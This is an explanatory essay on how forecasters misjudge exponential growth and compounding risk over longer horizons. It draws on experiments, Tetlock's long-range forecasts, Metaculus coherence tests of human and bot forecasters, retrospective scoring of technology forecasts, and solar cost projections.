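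Questions about loan repayments are an imperfect measure of the bias, since they require several calculations and people may guess a typical interest rate. Levy and Tasoff used their more direct measure to compare 296 participants' answers with their financial records. A person with no bias had between 55% and 90% more assets than a fully biased person with similar income, age and education. Levy and Tasoff warn that this does not show the bias caused the difference, and that having more savings may also teach people how interest works.

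Financial knowledge might explain some of the link between the bias and household finances. *Exponential Growth Bias and Financial Literacy* (Almenberg and Gerdes, 2012) found that, in a representative sample of Swedish adults, people with more financial knowledge were less biased. Almenberg and Gerdes argue that studies of the link can mislead unless they control for this knowledge. Königsheim and colleagues found no significant relationship between financial knowledge and the bias. Levy and Tasoff found none between α and success on their one-period question, though that question tests much less than a survey of financial literacy.

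In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (2016), Levy and Tasoff found that people tend to overrate their ability to deal with exponential growth, which may keep them from using a calculator or asking for help. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019), Cordes, Foltice and Langer offered participants help with the arithmetic and found that the amount they would pay for it was hardly related to how much it would improve their answers.

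### Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic

Researchers were able to study the bias in early 2020, while the exponential growth of COVID-19 was in the news every day. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked people to estimate the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, from 17 to 21 March. The average estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%.

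Participants in this study estimated case numbers that already existed, so it tested what they knew about the epidemic as well as how they thought about growth. The pattern could partly reflect ignorance of those numbers. People who are unsure of five figures may give answers close to a middle value, which will be too high at the start and too low at the end.

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) avoided this problem by telling people how fast an imaginary outbreak was growing. At 9% a day, the correct answer was 12,923 cases, but the median answer was 5,000, and 65% of the 116 respondents guessed too low. At 26% a day, the correct answer was 999,253, but the median was 15,000, and 90% of the 115 respondents guessed too low. The correct answer was 2.6 times the median at the lower rate and 67 times the median at the higher one.

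Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases people would prevent by slowing the outbreak from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer is 986,330, but the median answer was 8,600, and 94% of participants were too low. Part of this error comes from underestimating the faster outbreak, since nobody can prevent more cases than they expect. But Schonger and Sele had already found in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020) that this does not explain the whole error. They compared each person's answer with the difference between that person's own forecasts for the fast and slow outbreaks, which should be the same number. Among people who received growth rates and answered the prevention question first, 14% gave an answer equal to that difference and 66% gave a smaller one.

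These answers are incoherent, and they suggest that people who underestimate growth underestimate the effect of a change in the growth rate even more. At 10% a year, a quantity grows 6.7-fold in 20 years. At 12% it grows 9.6-fold, so a two-percentage-point disagreement about the rate changes the final figure by more than 40%.

### When people overestimate growth

A graph's scale can affect whether people underestimate or overestimate growth. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples rather than equal amounts, as they do on a linear scale, so steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 people graphs of an epidemic. Participants underestimated growth most on linear scales and when the epidemic was further advanced, but their predictions from logarithmic scales were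 close to correct. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), a later experiment, found that people underestimated future growth on a linear scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one.

People also overestimate growth when the rate varies. A gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves 1% less than at the start, although the two percentages average zero. Levy and Tasoff asked about an asset whose alternating gains and losses cancelled out. Only 20% of participants saw that its value would not change, while 58% thought it would rise and 22% thought it would fall. Growth that alternates between 60% and zero has a simple average of 30% a period, but steady growth of 26.5% would produce the same result.

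Chance makes this error worse. Levy and Tasoff describe an experiment by Ensthaler and colleagues (2013) in which participants considered an asset with an equal chance of gaining 70% or losing 60% in each period. The average return is 5% a period, but one gain and one loss together leave 68% of the original value. After 12 periods, with six of each, about 10% remains. Participants greatly overestimated this median outcome. A forecaster who takes a simple average of good and bad years could make the same mistake.

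Straight-line thinking also leads people to overestimate decline. A quantity that loses 10% a year still has 12% of its value after 20 years, but someone who subtracts 10% of the original amount each year will expect it to reach zero after 10. On Levy and Tasoff's questions about falling values, twice as many people underestimated the final value as overestimated it. The Utrecht students who continued falling series tended to make the opposite error when the decline was steep, underestimating how far the values would fall. They had to infer the rate from the numbers, whereas Levy and Tasoff told participants the rate.

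### From arithmetic to forecasting

In most of these experiments, the researchers fix the growth rate, and participants only have to calculate the result. Forecasters also have to judge whether growth will continue at the same rate. Schonger and Sele point out that most exponential processes eventually run into limits. Over a long period, a logistic curve, which starts out almost exponential and then levels off, may describe them better.

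A forecaster who underestimates compounding can therefore be accurate by luck. Suppose a quantity grows by 10% a year for ten years and then by 2% a year for another ten, ending at 3.2 times its original size. A forecaster who expects 10% growth throughout, but adds 10% of the original size each year instead of compounding, will predict a multiple of 3.0 and be nearly right. One who compounds the 10% correctly will predict 6.7, about twice the actual figure. So a forecaster who predicts 3.0 may have compounded badly or may expect growth to slow down.

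A researcher can distinguish an arithmetical mistake from an expected slowdown by asking forecasters for yearly growth rates as well as the final figure. A 3.0-fold increase over 20 years requires average compound growth of 5.6% a year, so a forecaster who predicts it while expecting 10% growth every year has made an arithmetical mistake. If the forecaster instead expects growth to fall from 10% to about 2%, the prediction can be consistent, and the disagreement is about whether the slowdown will happen, which experiments on compounding cannot settle.

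The bias also causes larger errors when growth is faster. Over 20 years, a straight-line forecast falls 6% short of the correct figure when growth is 2% a year, roughly the pace of a mature economy. It falls 25% short at 5%, 55% short at 10% and 87% short at 20%. Forecasters who reason in straight lines may therefore do well on slow-moving economic statistics but badly on a technology that improves quickly.

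Professional forecasters can also use a spreadsheet, which should remove the arithmetical error if they realise they need one. In Levy and Tasoff's study, the 6% of participants who said they had used an online calculator had a median α of 0.96, compared with 0.56 for those who had not. The calculator users may have been better at such problems anyway. Königsheim and colleagues gave everyone a scientific calculator, and using it did not reduce the bias. They note that people have to suspect a calculation problem before they will use a calculator.

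Forecasters also have to recognise exponential growth in irregular data before they can project it forward. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots with varying amounts of noise. Participants were accurate and largely unbiased when the trend was a straight line, but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. This task is closer to forecasting than a question about compound interest is, though the researchers still chose the underlying curve.

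Forecasters who compound correctly can still underestimate growth if the quantity consists of parts that grow at different rates. Levy and Tasoff give the example of $100 growing at 12% and $1,000 growing at 1%. The total grows by 2% in the first period, and a forecaster who compounds that 2% for 50 periods will predict about $3,000. The correct total is about $30,500, nearly all of it from the original $100. On one question of this kind, 74% of participants underestimated the effect of the faster-growing part. A forecaster can avoid the error by projecting each part on its own, but only if the data show the small, fast-growing part separately.

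## Do forecasters raise their probabilities enough when the period is longer?

In the experiments on repeated risk and compound growth, researchers gave participants the rate and could therefore mark each answer right or wrong. Forecasters of real events have to estimate every probability themselves. Nobody knows the true chance that a government will fall within three months or six, so researchers can only check whether the six-month forecast is consistent with the three-month one.

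### The Assad test

Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test of this in *Superforecasting* (2015). In early 2012, rebels were fighting in Syria's capital, but President Assad's regime still had well-armed supporters and powerful allies. The psychologist Barbara Mellers randomly assigned forecasters to two groups. She asked one group how likely the regime was to fall within three months, and the other how likely it was to fall within six.

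Her colleague Daniel Kahneman predicted temporal scope insensitivity. He expected people to answer an easier question instead, whether the arguments for the regime's fall were stronger than those against. That question has the same answer for any period. Mellers put the original question to ordinary forecasters and to superforecasters, generalists selected for their excellent records on short-range questions. The table compares their answers with the compounding formula.

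| Group | Three months | Six months | Six months, compounded from the three-month figure | Implied chance in the second three months, if the regime survives the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% | 10.6% |

The superforecasters came close to compounding the risk. Their answers imply that it fell moderately, from 15% in the first three months to 10.6% in the next three, which is easy to defend if the rebels' best chance came early. The ordinary forecasters' answers imply a drop from 40% to 1.7%, which is much harder to defend.

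No ordinary forecaster answered both versions, however, so none of them contradicted themselves. The result is also unusually extreme. On the other questions Mellers and her colleagues tested, ordinary forecasters did give higher probabilities for longer periods, but the difference was too small.

The superforecasters came from tournaments sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence community, in which thousands of people predicted world events. The top 2% each year became superforecasters and worked together in teams, as Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) explain in *How generalizable is good judgment?*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years running, although a group chosen partly for its luck would be expected to get worse. Mellers and colleagues list sensitivity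 to scope among the skills that superforecasters acquired, but superforecasters were also more intelligent and more motivated than other forecasters, and their teams shared more information, so the Assad test cannot show which of these factors explains their results.

It also gives little information about accuracy. Assad stayed in power until December 2024, so the answer to both questions was no. The superforecasters did better mainly because they gave lower probabilities for the shorter period. If the ordinary forecasters had compounded correctly from 40%, they would have said 64% for six months and been less accurate.

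### Forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested much longer periods with forecasts they collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Unlike the participants in the Assad test, each person gave probabilities for all three periods, 5, 10 and 25 years.

Both groups considered 21 possible nuclear powers, from Pakistan and North Korea to Sweden and terrorist groups. They estimated the chance that each would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

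Tetlock's team reminded the forecasters that an event cannot be less likely within ten years than within five, and asked them to judge how steeply the risk would rise. But the forecasters had only about a minute for each country.

Forecasters did take the length of the period into account. On average, their forecasts rose by 4 percentage points from 5 to 10 years and by another 8 points from 10 to 25 years. The averages that Tetlock and colleagues report for different groups of questions imply overall means of about 6% at 5 years, 11% at 10 and 19% at 25. Compounding from 6% would give 12% at 10 years and 27% at 25, so forecasters seem to have raised their 10-year forecasts by almost enough and their 25-year forecasts by too little.

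That comparison is misleading because the questions carried very different risks, and an average over such questions can look flat even when every forecast is coherent. If a forecaster gives one country a 60% chance of testing a weapon within five years and nine other countries no chance, the average is 6%. When the forecaster compounds the risk correctly, the first country's probability rises to 84% over ten years and 99% over 25, while the others stay at zero. The average therefore rises only to 8% and then 10%.

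### Compounding, adding or standing still

To avoid this problem, Tetlock and colleagues analysed each set of three forecasts separately. They took a person's five-year forecast for a question, calculated what compounding and simple addition would each give for 10 and 25 years, and measured how far the person's own forecasts were from those figures. For example, if someone said 20% for five years, 50% for 10 and 80% for 25, compounding would give 36% and 67% for the two later periods, an average of 13.5 percentage points away from their forecasts. Addition would give 40% and 100%, an average of 15 points away.

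Across 2,172 such sets, the forecasts were on average 8 points away from compounding and 10 points away from addition. The difference was statistically reliable, so compounding describes the forecasts better than addition does.

This does not mean that people were compounding, because on this measure their forecasts were about as close to a third rule that the comparison did not include. Under that rule, people simply repeat their five-year forecast. The forecasts were on average 4 points above the five-year figure at 10 years and 12 points above it at 25. If nobody lowered a forecast, the average distance from this rule is 8 points, about the same as from compounding. Tetlock and colleagues could rule out the idea that everybody repeated their five-year forecast, since the average rise was clearly above zero.

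Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or higher gave forecasts for longer periods that were lower than compounding their five-year figure would produce. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that these forecasters anchored on their first answer and adjusted it too little.

Part of the shortfall may come from the answer scale, which ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. Forecasters had to round any probability below 5% down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The table shows what two perfectly coherent forecasters would have answered on this scale.

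| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster's belief | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| First forecaster's answer | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| Compounded from the first answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second forecaster's belief | 6% | 12% | 27% |
| Second forecaster's answer | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Compounded from the first answer | 10% | 19% | 41% |

If two forecasters compound correctly but both round their first answer to 10%, the one who meant 14% will seem to raise the probability too much for the longer period, and the one who meant 6% will seem to raise it too little. Most of the events were unlikely, so people who answered 10% may have meant 6% more often than 14%. In that case, some of them would seem to anchor on their first answer when they were only rounding. Rounding matters less for people who started at 40% or 50%.

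Tetlock and colleagues also consider whether the formula wrongly treats the risk of a border change as constant over 25 years. They accept that the risk may have varied in some periods of history but deny that it did from 1997 to 2022.

The outcomes leave some doubt about whether the risk stayed constant over time. By their count, changes had occurred on about 10% of the 40 border questions after 5 years, 13% after 10 and 23% after 25, or roughly four changes in the first five years, one in the next five and four in the last 15. If the rate from the first five years had continued, the totals would have been 19% after 10 years and 41% after 25. The numbers are too small to show that the risk fell for any one country, but some slowing is likely in a list that mixes stable and unstable borders, because the most unstable ones tend to change first.

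### Nuclear war over a hundred years

In 1997, Tetlock's team also asked the 34 forecasters for the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Eleven of them were experts on proliferation. The table compares each group's average with the probabilities implied by a constant hazard that matches the group's ten-year figure.

| Period | Experts | Constant hazard from 5% | Non-experts | Constant hazard from 13% |
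|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

On average, the experts raise their probabilities enough when the period is longer. Their averages match a constant hazard at 25 and 100 years and exceed it at 50. The non-experts' averages rise far too slowly for a constant hazard, implying a risk of about 1.4% a year in the first decade and 0.4% a year over the next 15 years. After that, the two groups nearly agree.

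But an average over people who disagree would level off over longer periods anyway, for the same reason as an average over countries with different risks. If people see a high risk, their probabilities soon approach 100% and cannot go much higher, while the probabilities of people who see no risk stay at zero. The non-experts' answers for the first decade varied widely, with an average of 13% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

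Suppose that 14 of the 23 non-experts thought nuclear war impossible and the other nine gave it a one-in-three chance in ten years. Their average and standard deviation would match the real ones. If they all compounded correctly, the group's averages would be 13%, 25%, 34% and 38%. The actual 100-year average of 42% is higher than the 38% in this example, so it could come from a group that made no mistakes. The 75% in the table is correct only if everyone in the group agrees.

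Disagreement does not fully explain the 25-year figure. For a given average and spread, forecasters who compound risk correctly have the lowest 25-year average when some say "impossible" and the rest all give the same higher probability. That minimum is about 25% here, but the non-experts' average was 18%. Either some of them raised their probabilities too little, or they expected the danger to fall or were unsure of the rate.

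The result of the Assad test is harder to explain by disagreement among forecasters. If half of the ordinary forecasters had said 10% for three months and the other half 70%, the average would have been 40%. If each had compounded perfectly, the average for six months would have been 55%, well above the 41% given by the group asked about six months.

Disagreement among the experts cannot explain their high figure for 50 years, because it only lowers such averages. They may have believed the danger would grow, but the coarse scale is a simpler explanation, since an expert who put the ten-year chance at 3% or 4% had to answer zero. If the experts' true ten-year average was 7%, for example, a constant hazard would give 30% after 50 years, close to their answer of 29%.

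Forecasters who considered deterrence fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear war for every period, which fits the idea that people form a general sense of how prone deterrence is to fail. The correlation rose from 0.55 for 10 years to 0.77 for 100 years, where 1 would be a perfect match. This increase suggests that they let the danger build up over time, because the correlation should have been about the same for every period if they had simply reported their general sense as a probability. However, rounding at low probabilities would also weaken the 10-year correlation.

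### Did the forecasts rise as fast as events?

Tetlock and colleagues also compared the forecasts with what happened by 2022. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the average forecast and the share of events that occurred.

| Subject | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | +2 | 0 | +6 |
| Border changes | −3 | −1 | −3 |

Forecasters overestimated proliferation and underestimated border changes. Tetlock and colleagues call only the five-year underestimate of border changes statistically significant, although their 95% interval for 25 years also excludes zero. Because the same people made opposite errors on the same scale, advice to raise every long-range forecast would have improved their forecasts of border changes but worsened those of proliferation.

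The changes from left to right show that, on average, forecasters raised their probabilities by about as much as the frequency of events rose, or by slightly more. For borders, the gap between the forecasts and the actual frequency was the same at five years and at 25. The proliferation forecasts rose by four points more than the frequency of events. If the forecasters' main fault had been failing to raise their probabilities, their 25-year forecasts should have fallen further below the actual frequency than their five-year forecasts did.

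This result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers, and they counted as five positive answers out of 42 because two of the countries were on both lists. Two or three more tests would have eliminated the overestimate. Errors on individual countries may also cancel out in the averages.

Proliferation experts gave much better forecasts than non-experts on individual countries. For countries that went on to test a weapon within 25 years, experts had given an average probability of 72% and non-experts 52%. For countries that did not, experts had given 9% and non-experts 13%. Tetlock and colleagues found no such advantage for specialists on borders.

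Tetlock and colleagues argue that the proliferation experts were also more coherent, because their forecasts came closest to the compounding formula. This would suggest that people who adjust their probabilities well for longer periods also forecast well. But when they tested whether expertise predicted a forecaster's distance from the formula, they found no statistically significant relationship. Only 15 proliferation experts took part over the two years, too few to detect a modest effect.

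Other research partly supports the idea. Mellers and colleagues report that most studies have found only a weak link between coherence and accuracy. When they gave reasoning problems to superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates, the superforecasters' answers were at least as coherent as the others'. But the problems covered skills such as revising a probability after new evidence, and none involved longer periods. Mellers and colleagues also cite studies in which giving more weight to coherent people improved a group's combined forecast by more than 30%, which suggests that coherence can help identify good forecasters.

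For nuclear war, events are an even weaker guide to whose probabilities were right. The experts scored better than the non-experts at 10 and 25 years because they gave lower probabilities and no war occurred. If one had broken out before 2007, the non-experts would have scored better. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we can observe only one course of history, so nobody can tell whether the true risk was tiny or as high as 5% a year. Even at 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 25 years.

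### Evidence from forecasting platforms

In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus, a platform that collects and scores forecasts, tested whether forecasts were consistent across different amounts rather than different periods. For example, it asked for the chance that the total value of all cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion on a given date, the chance that it would exceed $2 trillion, and the chance that it would lie between the two. The first probability must equal the sum of the other two.

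For ten professional forecasters, the sum of the two parts was on average 1.02 times the whole, very close to the correct ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.24 for a team of the best forecasting bots, which are programs that use language models to answer the questions, and most individual bots did considerably worse. The same rule applies to time, since the chance of an event within ten years equals the chance within five plus the chance that it first happens in the following five. But these results are for amounts, so they don't prove that a forecaster would also handle periods well.

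The next quarter's results suggest that it helps to see related questions together. The winning bot's creator, Phil Godzin, thought that much of its success came from grouping such questions and answering them together. Metaculus reports that in the previous quarter, bots' probabilities for the possible answers to a single question had often added up to more than 150%. Tetlock's forecasters likewise saw all their periods together, with a reminder that the risk could not fall as the period got longer. Their forecasts may therefore be more coherent than those of people who answer a ten-year question one month and a 25-year question the next.

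Scoring on a platform can also distort long-range forecasts, even if the forecaster understands how risk adds up. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports strong evidence that time preferences affect real forecasts and made those in a Metaculus tournament less accurate. Suppose that a question closes as soon as the event happens and that a forecaster cares 5% less about a score for each year of delay. The forecaster then cares more about being wrong if the event happens in year 10 than about being wrong if it hasn't happened by year 20. If they believe the event has a 20% chance of happening within 20 years, most likely around year 10, reporting 29% maximizes their expected score after this discount. For a one-year question with the same 20% chance, the best forecast to report is just over 20%.

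This incentive raises forecasts more for long periods than for short ones, so it could hide a failure to compound. According to the paper, the distortion should grow with the length of the forecast, but the sample consists mainly of short-term questions.

Some designers of forecasting bots now warn their bots about scope insensitivity. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions telling a bot to estimate the chance of a bankruptcy over one, two and five years and keep the answers consistent. According to the instructions, a bot that gives 40% for 12 months might give 10% for three, which is 40% divided by four. At a constant hazard, the three-month figure should be 12%, since four quarters at 10% compound to only 34%.

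## Does the record of technology forecasts show underestimation over long horizons?

If exponential growth bias carries over from experiments to real forecasts, we would expect people to underestimate any technology that improves by a steady percentage each year, especially over long horizons. A similar saying popular among technologists, Amara's law, is that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

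Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the saying to 1978 and attributes it to Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting think tank. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, is less sure of the date and reports that colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. The idea was circulating by 1965, when the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider called it a "modern maxim" that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten.

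Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes the law to two separate mistakes. People excited about a new technology forget the mundane reasons why it has little immediate impact, and they also overlook how its consequences compound.

### What would confirm Amara's law

Testing Amara's law means checking whether forecast errors change from overestimates to underestimates as the horizon lengthens. Suppose that use of a new technology stays flat for five years while engineers fix its faults, then doubles every two years. A forecaster instead expects use to grow from the start, adding the starting amount every year. After five years, the forecast is 6 times the starting level, but actual use hasn't changed. After 10 years, the forecast is 11 times the starting level and actual use is 5.7 times. After 15 years, the forecast is 16 times and actual use is 32 times, so the overestimate has become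 an underestimate.

Many technology forecasts give a date for an event instead of a quantity. If the law holds for these forecasts, events forecast for the near future will tend to happen late and events forecast for the distant future will tend to happen early. An even balance of early and late events across all horizons neither confirms nor refutes the law, because short-range optimism and long-range pessimism could cancel out. The law also doesn't define "short run" and "long run", so a defender can always move the boundary between them after seeing the data.

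### Hit rates by horizon

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned the largest study of long-range forecasts, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including a RAND study of expert opinion, NASA outlooks and United Nations reports. The team could establish what had happened for 435 of the forecasts. Of these, 128 were about technology and the rest were about subjects such as population, energy and the economy.

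A forecast counted as a hit if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A 10-year forecast therefore had a margin of three years each way, and a 30-year forecast had nine. Mullins compared the hit rates with random guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time on average across horizons from 1 to 36 years. The appendix also gives the random-guess rate for each horizon, and using those rates changes the comparison considerably.

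| Horizon | Forecasts | Hit rate | Hit rate of a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 13–22% |
| Over 20 years | 260 | 36% | 23–38% |

The hit rate stays level across horizons, with no significant difference in Mullins's results. But the margin for error grows with the horizon, so a level hit rate means that skill declines. The 10-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing. Many of the longest forecasts ran from the late 1960s to 2000, and at 33 years a random guess succeeds about 35% of the time, which is roughly how often the forecasters were right.

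*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by an overlapping team, covered only technology and did find that accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that the study's hit rates were 38–39% for forecasts of up to 10 years and 14% for longer ones, under the same 30% rule. They add that the study excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

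### Early or late?

Hit rates show how often forecasters missed, but Amara's law concerns the direction of the misses. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time to an event as often as they underestimated it. Their sample mixed short and long horizons, so this even split could in principle hide errors that went one way at short horizons and the other way at long ones.

Mullins provides a better test of the second half of Amara's law because every forecast was long-range. Early and late arrivals were about equally common there too, and Mullins found no trend when plotting the errors against the length of the forecast. Combining the averages for the different forecasting methods gives an arrival about one year earlier than predicted. This is consistent with the law, but the error is small for forecasts that mostly looked more than 20 years ahead.

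Even that small lean towards early arrival probably exaggerates how pessimistic the forecasters were, because only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis had an arrival date that could be judged early or late. Many of the other 187 predicted things that had not happened by the time of the study, and any that never happen will be the most extreme overestimates.

Mullins's analysis included 58 forecasts based on expert opinion, nearly all from RAND's 1964 study. Only 19 of the predicted events had a known arrival date, and these arrived on average six years earlier than the experts expected. That average is weak evidence that experts underestimate technology, because it excludes the 39 forecasts with no arrival date. The full list suggests that the experts were probably too bold.

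Kott and Perconti judged long-range forecasting much more favourably. They collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each prediction had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.76.

That score can't be compared directly with a 14% hit rate, because Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed by 2020, while Fye's team asked whether it arrived close to the predicted year. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a weapon forecast for 2020 that was ready in 2003 counts as fully correct. Their study could therefore detect underestimation only in a few negative forecasts, such as a prediction that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they also did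 not count technologies that nobody predicted, which they consider just as serious a failure.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) examines 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener described in 1967 as very likely before the end of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, and more than half of the innovations did not occur in the twentieth century. The most common error over this 33-year horizon was therefore overestimation.

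Computers and communications were the exception, with about 80% of those forecasts correct. Albright attributes this to rising capability and falling cost, trends already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those that act physically, such as guns and vehicles. Forecasters did best in the fields that grew fastest, at least in predicting whether a technology would exist, which suggests that missed compounding was not their main source of error. Neither study tested whether they foresaw how cheap or widespread the technologies would become.

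### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser explained why he had learned little from exercises like these, including the one his organisation had paid for. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of users, this happened decades earlier than if it means billions, so whether the forecast was too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on the definition.

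Precise forecasts can also be hard to check, because statistical agencies may no longer publish the necessary figures. Forecasters rarely stated their confidence, so a failed forecast they considered unlikely looks the same as one they considered nearly certain. Most exercises also lacked a simple rival forecast, such as a continuation of the past trend, that would show how difficult the questions were. Few planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy. Without random assignment, nobody can tell whether one method beat another because it was better or because its users picked easier questions. Muehlhauser was also unsure how far lessons from old exercises would apply to his own organisation's forecasts.

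Another problem is that Mullins's study scored every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, NASA forecast which antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the scorers recorded an error of 13 years, although the forecast described 1985 correctly. Another forecast put the share of Canadian women in registered employment at 55.2% in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, about three percentage points higher, but the scorers recorded an error of five years because employment had reached 55% in 1985.

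Both of these cases enter the data as events that came early. So do several of the 12 outliers that Mullins removed, including five in which the event had happened before the forecast was made. One RAND forecast was for soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, and the scorers matched it to the bazooka of 1942. Open Philanthropy warns against drawing major conclusions from the study. But the flaws described here would mostly make forecasters appear to underestimate progress, and the study still found hardly any sign of the long-run underestimation that Amara's law describes.

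A dispute in 2022 showed how much the results depend on whose forecasts are scored. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had commissioned Arb Research to grade predictions by three science-fiction writers. Of the predictions the graders could clearly mark right or wrong, Arthur C. Clarke got 47% right, Isaac Asimov 44% and Robert Heinlein 24%. Karnofsky concluded that the track record of futurists "seems fine". Dan Luu, a software engineer who writes about prediction, disagreed. He scored a different group, mostly professional futurists, and marked vague claims more severely. Most of the futurists he could rate scored 10% or less.

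Whether to side with Karnofsky or Luu depends on whether one thinks 45% is respectable for predictions made decades ahead or wants predictions reliable enough to use. Neither number can be used to test Amara's law, because a percentage of correct predictions doesn't show whether technologies arrived earlier or later than forecast. Ray Kurzweil, one of Luu's low scorers, is best known for projecting exponential trends, so his misses are unlikely to come from ignoring them.

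### Solar power

Solar power is the best-known case of underestimated growth. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, and at the end of 2024 the International Renewable Energy Agency counted about 1,865 GW. The 2009 projection implied average additions of 10.5 GW a year, but the world added about 450 GW in 2024.

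The IEA made similar errors for years. Successive editions of its *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly additions staying roughly level, while actual additions kept climbing. The agency replies that its scenarios show what would follow from stated assumptions about government policy and are not forecasts. This describes the method fairly, but many readers used the main scenario as a forecast, and the assumptions repeatedly erred in the same direction.

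Cost projections were also too pessimistic. In their 2022 paper *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues gathered 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from large computer models used to study climate policy, and their average was 2.6% a year. None reached 6%, and the actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would have cut the cost by 23%, while the actual rate cut it by 80%.

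Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts of 2019 costs for several energy technologies, gathered in structured interviews, with forecasts from simple statistical models that extend past data. The models did better overall, but both approaches underestimated progress for almost every technology. The models account for compounding, so their errors must have another source. Meng and colleagues point to changes across the energy sector, driven by policy and markets, that made costs fall faster than before.

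### Extending a trend

The models in that comparison rest on two regularities. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly for any technology whose cost or performance changes by a steady percentage a year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright derived from aircraft production in 1936, ties cost to experience instead of time. Each doubling of the total number ever made cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. In symbols, if Q is total production to date,

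cost = a × Q^(−b)

and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b).

The two laws give the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate but differ when growth speeds up or slows down. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, which is roughly the record for solar panels, then b is 0.32. At that value, the cost falls by about 9% a year when total production grows by 35% a year, but by only 3% a year when it grows by 10%. A modeller who underestimates growth in solar installations will therefore also underestimate how fast costs fall.

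Past trends do not continue exactly, so a forecaster also needs to know how wide a range to give. Farmer and Lafond, in their 2016 paper *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount μ plus a random shock whose typical size is K. The central forecast for T years ahead simply continues the average. If a forecaster has estimated μ from m past yearly changes and the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

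K² × (T + T²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks that will accumulate over T years. The second comes from not knowing the true trend, and it grows with the square of the horizon because an error in the yearly rate repeats every year. The table applies the formula to a technology with 20 years of data, a μ of −0.10 (a fall of nearly 10% a year) and a K of 0.15. It shows costs as percentages of today's and assumes K is known.

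| Years ahead | Central forecast | 90% range | Share of variance from the uncertain trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 33–112% | 20% |
| 10 | 37% | 14–96% | 33% |
| 20 | 14% | 3–64% | 50% |

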